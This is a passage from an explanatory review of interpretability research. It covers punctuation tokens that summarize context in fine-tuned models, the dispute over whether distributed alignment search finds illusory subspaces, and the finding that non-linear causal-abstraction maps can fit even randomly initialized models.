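Chauhan and Geiger (2024), in *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, found the same pattern in a logical reasoning task. They trained GPT-2 small on RuleTaker, a dataset of short logic puzzles in which the model answers a question about a set of facts and rules. The model gathered crucial information about the sentences and rules at the full stops.

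In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues found that punctuation and small words such as "the" carry a surprising amount of context, and that deleting them from the text lowers scores on two benchmarks, even where they seem irrelevant. This fits with summarization but is weaker evidence for it, because removing commas or articles also makes a text harder to read.

A follow-up by Chauhan and a different team, *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary et al., 2026), suggests that the pattern is far from universal. The team trained GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model on RuleTaker. At each layer, they zeroed the activations of full stops and question marks to test whether they were necessary, then zeroed the activations of all other tokens to test whether punctuation was sufficient. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of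 12 layers in GPT-2 small, one of 24 in DeepSeek, and none in Gemma. At three layers, punctuation alone was enough for Gemma to answer but was not necessary, so the same information must also have been available at other tokens.

Chauhan and colleagues also swapped the first full stop between two puzzles and asked about the sentence it came from. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that matched the swap jumped from about 20% to about 60% at one layer and then fell back. The effect peaked at the same layer in GPT-2 small, while the swap had little effect in Gemma. The project came out of AI Safety Camp, which is separate from MATS, and Chauhan thanks Geiger for guidance in its early stages.

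Tigges and colleagues had expected summarization to become more important as models handled longer texts, but in Chauhan and colleagues' experiments the model with the shortest context window relied on punctuation most. Three models are too few to show why, especially since they also differ in size and training. Chauhan and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2 small's weights but made only small adjustments to the other two models. They suggest that context window length may matter, or that Gemma behaves differently because it learned from a larger model's outputs.

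## Whether a subspace found by patching is one the model uses

A subspace can pass the swapping test of distributed alignment search (DAS) even if the network doesn't use it in ordinary runs. Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange, who were MATS scholars, and their colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Geiger and others reject that label in their reply. A 2025 paper shows that the problem gets much worse when the search is not limited to linear subspaces.

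### How a patch can create a variable

Makelov and colleagues explain the effect with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number x, computes three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and adds them up using the output weights (0, 2, 1). The output is x, and it comes entirely from the third unit, because the first unit also equals x but has a weight of 0, and the second has a weight of 2 but is always 0.

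Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third unit alone, and patch along it from x = 3 into x = 1:

1. The hidden states are (3, 0, 3) and (1, 0, 1), so they differ by (2, 0, 2).
2. Along v, this difference measures √2.
3. Adding √2 times v, which is (1, 1, 0), to the base state gives (2, 1, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.

The output changes from 1 to 3, as if the patch had replaced the variable x, although the third unit still has the value 1. Patching only the first unit or only the second would leave the output at 1.

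The trick requires two directions. One is "causally disconnected", which means it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The other is "dormant", which means it would affect the output but does not normally vary. When v mixes the two, the difference between the runs comes from the disconnected part and the effect on the output comes from the dormant part. This effect is largest when v contains equal amounts of both.

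In a transformer, this can naturally happen in the hidden activations of an MLP layer, a block that processes one text position at a time. Each attention head and each MLP layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector that later layers read. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and an MLP layer has 3,072 hidden activations, so at least 2,304 dimensions of those activations cannot affect the layer's output.

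Suppose that early heads write a feature into the residual stream, later heads read it, and an MLP layer in between plays no part. The MLP layer still receives the feature, so its hidden activations vary with the feature, including in dimensions that don't affect the layer's output. Its output matrix can also produce any vector in the residual stream, so some hidden direction would write the feature if anything activated that direction. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect most MLP layers in this position to contain an illusory direction.

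They checked that the layer's non-linear step does not destroy the feature. They shifted the residual stream along random directions and trained a linear classifier to detect the shift from the hidden activations. The classifier's mean accuracy was 87% when the shift was 1% of the residual vector's length and 99.6% when it was 10%.

### The experiment on names

The main experiment uses indirect object identification. Given "Then Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to", the model should continue with "Anna". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how GPT-2 small does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8, counting from 0, signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to find the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

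Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for one direction carrying the order of the names in the hidden activations of that MLP layer, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They tested each direction on names, objects, places and a sentence template that had not appeared in training. They then removed the direction's disconnected part and patched along the rest. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything downstream, so for that direction they instead removed the part that the three main name-copying heads do not read.

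The table shows how much each patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong names. At 100% the gap disappears on average, and above that the wrong name tends to score higher. The last column gives the share of answers that flipped.

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in the gap (%) | Flipped answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP layer: all hidden activations | −8 | 0.0 |
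| MLP layer: DAS direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP layer: DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Residual stream: entire vector | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream: DAS direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Patching one direction in the MLP layer closed almost half the gap, although replacing all the hidden activations slightly widened it. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect after the same removal.

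The direction in the residual stream also passed tests that did not depend on patching. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects the name-copying heads' attention was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for two random directions. Of the heads and MLP layers that Makelov and colleagues examined, only the heads already known to send the signal wrote different values along this direction for the two name orders.

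Two further experiments support their reading of the MLP result. A larger subspace did not solve the problem. Patching 100 dimensions in the MLP layer closed 62% of the gap and flipped 13% of answers. These figures fell to 17% and 2% once they separated the disconnected parts from the rest, so that one could no longer activate the other.

They also made a copy of the MLP layer with random weights, scaled to produce outputs of normal size, and trained DAS on its hidden activations. To keep the model working, they left the real layer in place and added only the change that the patch made to the random layer's output. DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect than the one in the real layer. A random layer has learned nothing about names, so the layer's position in the network must be enough for DAS to find such a direction.

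### Changing facts

The second setting was factual recall in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts from eight relations, such as which city a landmark is in. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model give one fact's answer for the other, such as saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The patches often worked, but not after the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction. Replacing all of the layer's hidden activations had a negligible effect.

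This result helps explain why ROME, a model-editing method from 2022, can change a fact even in layers that do not seem to store it, as Peter Hase and colleagues later found. ROME adds a matrix of the form abᵀ to the output matrix W of one MLP layer. This matrix has rank one, so everything it adds to the output lies along the single vector a.

Patching along v from activations u_B into u_A adds this to the layer's output:

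((u_B − u_A) · v) Wv

A rank-one edit adds (b · u_A)a. If a is the vector above and we choose b so that b · u_A = 1, the edit makes the same change as the patch. So for every patch along a single direction, there is a rank-one edit that does the same thing at that token. The edit also applies at all other tokens, but this made little difference in practice.

The link also roughly holds in reverse, since in layers 20 to 35 Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits with an intervention on one direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention's score for installing the new fact fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. Using a dormant pathway is not a flaw in an edit, which is meant to change the model, but a successful edit does not show that the layer stored the fact.

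Makelov and colleagues still recommend using DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no earlier component can send information around the patch at that token position. They also want evidence beyond the change in the final answer. Their own work suggests checking whether the effect survives without the disconnected part, which components write to the subspace and which read it, and whether the subspace behaves sensibly on ordinary text.

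### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept the mathematics but regard these cases as discoveries about distributed representations. The inputs determine the directions in which activations vary, and there is no reason for this variation to avoid dimensions that later layers ignore. A genuine representation may therefore have a disconnected part.

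Their example is the direction (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as clearly genuine. Part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output, since 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. The remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 gives 5 along the full direction but only 1.8, or 20% of the change, with the remainder, so the test would reject a genuine direction.

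This calculation depends on the remainder keeping its reduced length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues scale it back to length 1 before patching, which makes the output 5, the full effect. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling and expect it to make matters worse, but the arithmetic shows the opposite.

That does not make the test useful in the toy network, because the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes. The network outputs only one number, so every direction with any effect leaves a remainder along the same line. In GPT-2 small, the part of the MLP layer that affects its output has 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish directions.

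Wu and colleagues' better argument is that nothing in the mathematics favours the original axes. If (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2 replace the first two axes, the hidden state becomes (x/√2, −x/√2, x) and the output weights become (√2, √2, 1). The network now computes x − x + x, and patching the first coordinate replaces the first x, which is enough to change the answer. In this description, the supposedly illusory direction is one of two places where the network copies its input.

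Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network. For GPT-2, they reply that doing the same would mean mixing MLP activations with residual stream activations, although research has found that different components do different jobs. They also doubt that networks often contain strong signals that almost exactly cancel. Their best evidence is the experiment with random weights, since it is hard to see why an untrained layer would contain a meaningful copy of the name order.

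### How strong the evidence is

The two sides also disagree about how to interpret the 4.2% of answers that flipped. Wu and colleagues think such a low figure means that DAS found nothing in the MLP layer. They got about 4% there themselves, compared with 70% in the residual stream. They object that the score gap can shrink by a large fraction when nothing important has changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap halves but the answer stays the same.

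Makelov and colleagues respond that several heads carry the name signal, so a single component should not be expected to flip many answers. Their numbers are also far from the example in the reply. The average gap was about 3.3, or odds of roughly 27 to 1 for the right name. Closing 46.7% of it would leave odds of about 6 to 1, a substantial loss of confidence even though the model still picks the right name.

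Still, a researcher who reported only interchange intervention accuracy would not have mistaken 4.2% for success. The patches on facts flipped many more answers, but Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction may match only an algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and it would probably fail on other facts. So neither experiment produced an illusory subspace that flips most answers on new examples.

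The criticism matters less for the link to ROME, which also edits one fact at a time, but it does limit what can be concluded from the experiment about DAS with proper training and test sets. The conference paper that Geiger co-authored notes that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The introduction to the original preprint lacks this qualification.

Wu and colleagues also used DAS to trace where the name signal appears. Accuracy was 11% at the input to layer 8, 48% at the output of its attention heads and 69% at the end of the layer. Each head alone gave 0%, so the signal seems to be spread across them. Both teams therefore agree that attention, not the MLP layer, supplies the name order in layer 8. Their agreement makes it less surprising that Geiger co-wrote both papers, though he does not explain in either how he reconciles them.

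### When the search is not limited to subspaces

DAS only rotates the activations, but causal abstraction in general allows any reversible re-description. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this freedom, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The theorem covers swaps between inputs, including repeated swaps, and it has five assumptions:

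- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for real models, and they show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, ignoring rounding. The assumptions help explain the result. If the activations identify the input exactly, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's output and set the activations so that the later layers produce it. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

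The theorem does not establish that such a map can be learned from limited data or that it would work on new inputs, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps and measured their accuracy on held-out examples. They used a reversible neural network in place of the rotation and began with Geiger's task of comparing two pairs of objects. Accuracy for the two equality checks dropped in the third layer with rotations, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. With non-linear maps, it exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

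For one hypothesis, an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small. So far, the "any algorithm" result shows only that a suitable map exists, and training may not find it.

The results on indirect object identification are more worrying. Sutter and colleagues looked for a variable representing the order of the names in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size, even though these models cannot do the task. Since the map is reversible, it leaves an ordinary run unchanged, so the models still gave wrong answers without a swap. The dispute over illusions did not cover this case, in which a map is nearly perfect on held-out examples but the model performs no corresponding computation.

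Rotations were a much better test. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect accuracy from the start, while the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's performance and approached 100% only at the end of training. But restricting the map to a rotation assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes do not. Researchers who drop the assumption have no agreed way to decide how complex a map may be. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers studying probes had the same problem and never settled it.

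Geiger came closest to an answer a month later, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025). He and his coauthors connect the problem to an old one in philosophy. If any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, it is trivial to say that a system carries out a computation. They acknowledge that looser limits on the mapping may lead researchers to credit a system with too many representations.

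In one of their examples, a circuit compares a₁ with a₂, separately computes the answer to the whole comparison task from all four inputs, and outputs that answer. It has no variable for whether a₃ equals a₄. But the left-hand comparison and the final answer together determine the right-hand comparison, so a simple reversible re-description is enough to turn the circuit into one that makes both comparisons and then combines them.

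To address such questions, Geiger and colleagues propose judging an account of a network partly by whether it generalizes to new cases and predicts them correctly. Sutter and colleagues' theorem leaves room for this test because it does not cover new inputs. But the maps for the random Pythia models also worked on held-out examples of the same kind, so a useful test would need inputs that differ more from the training data.
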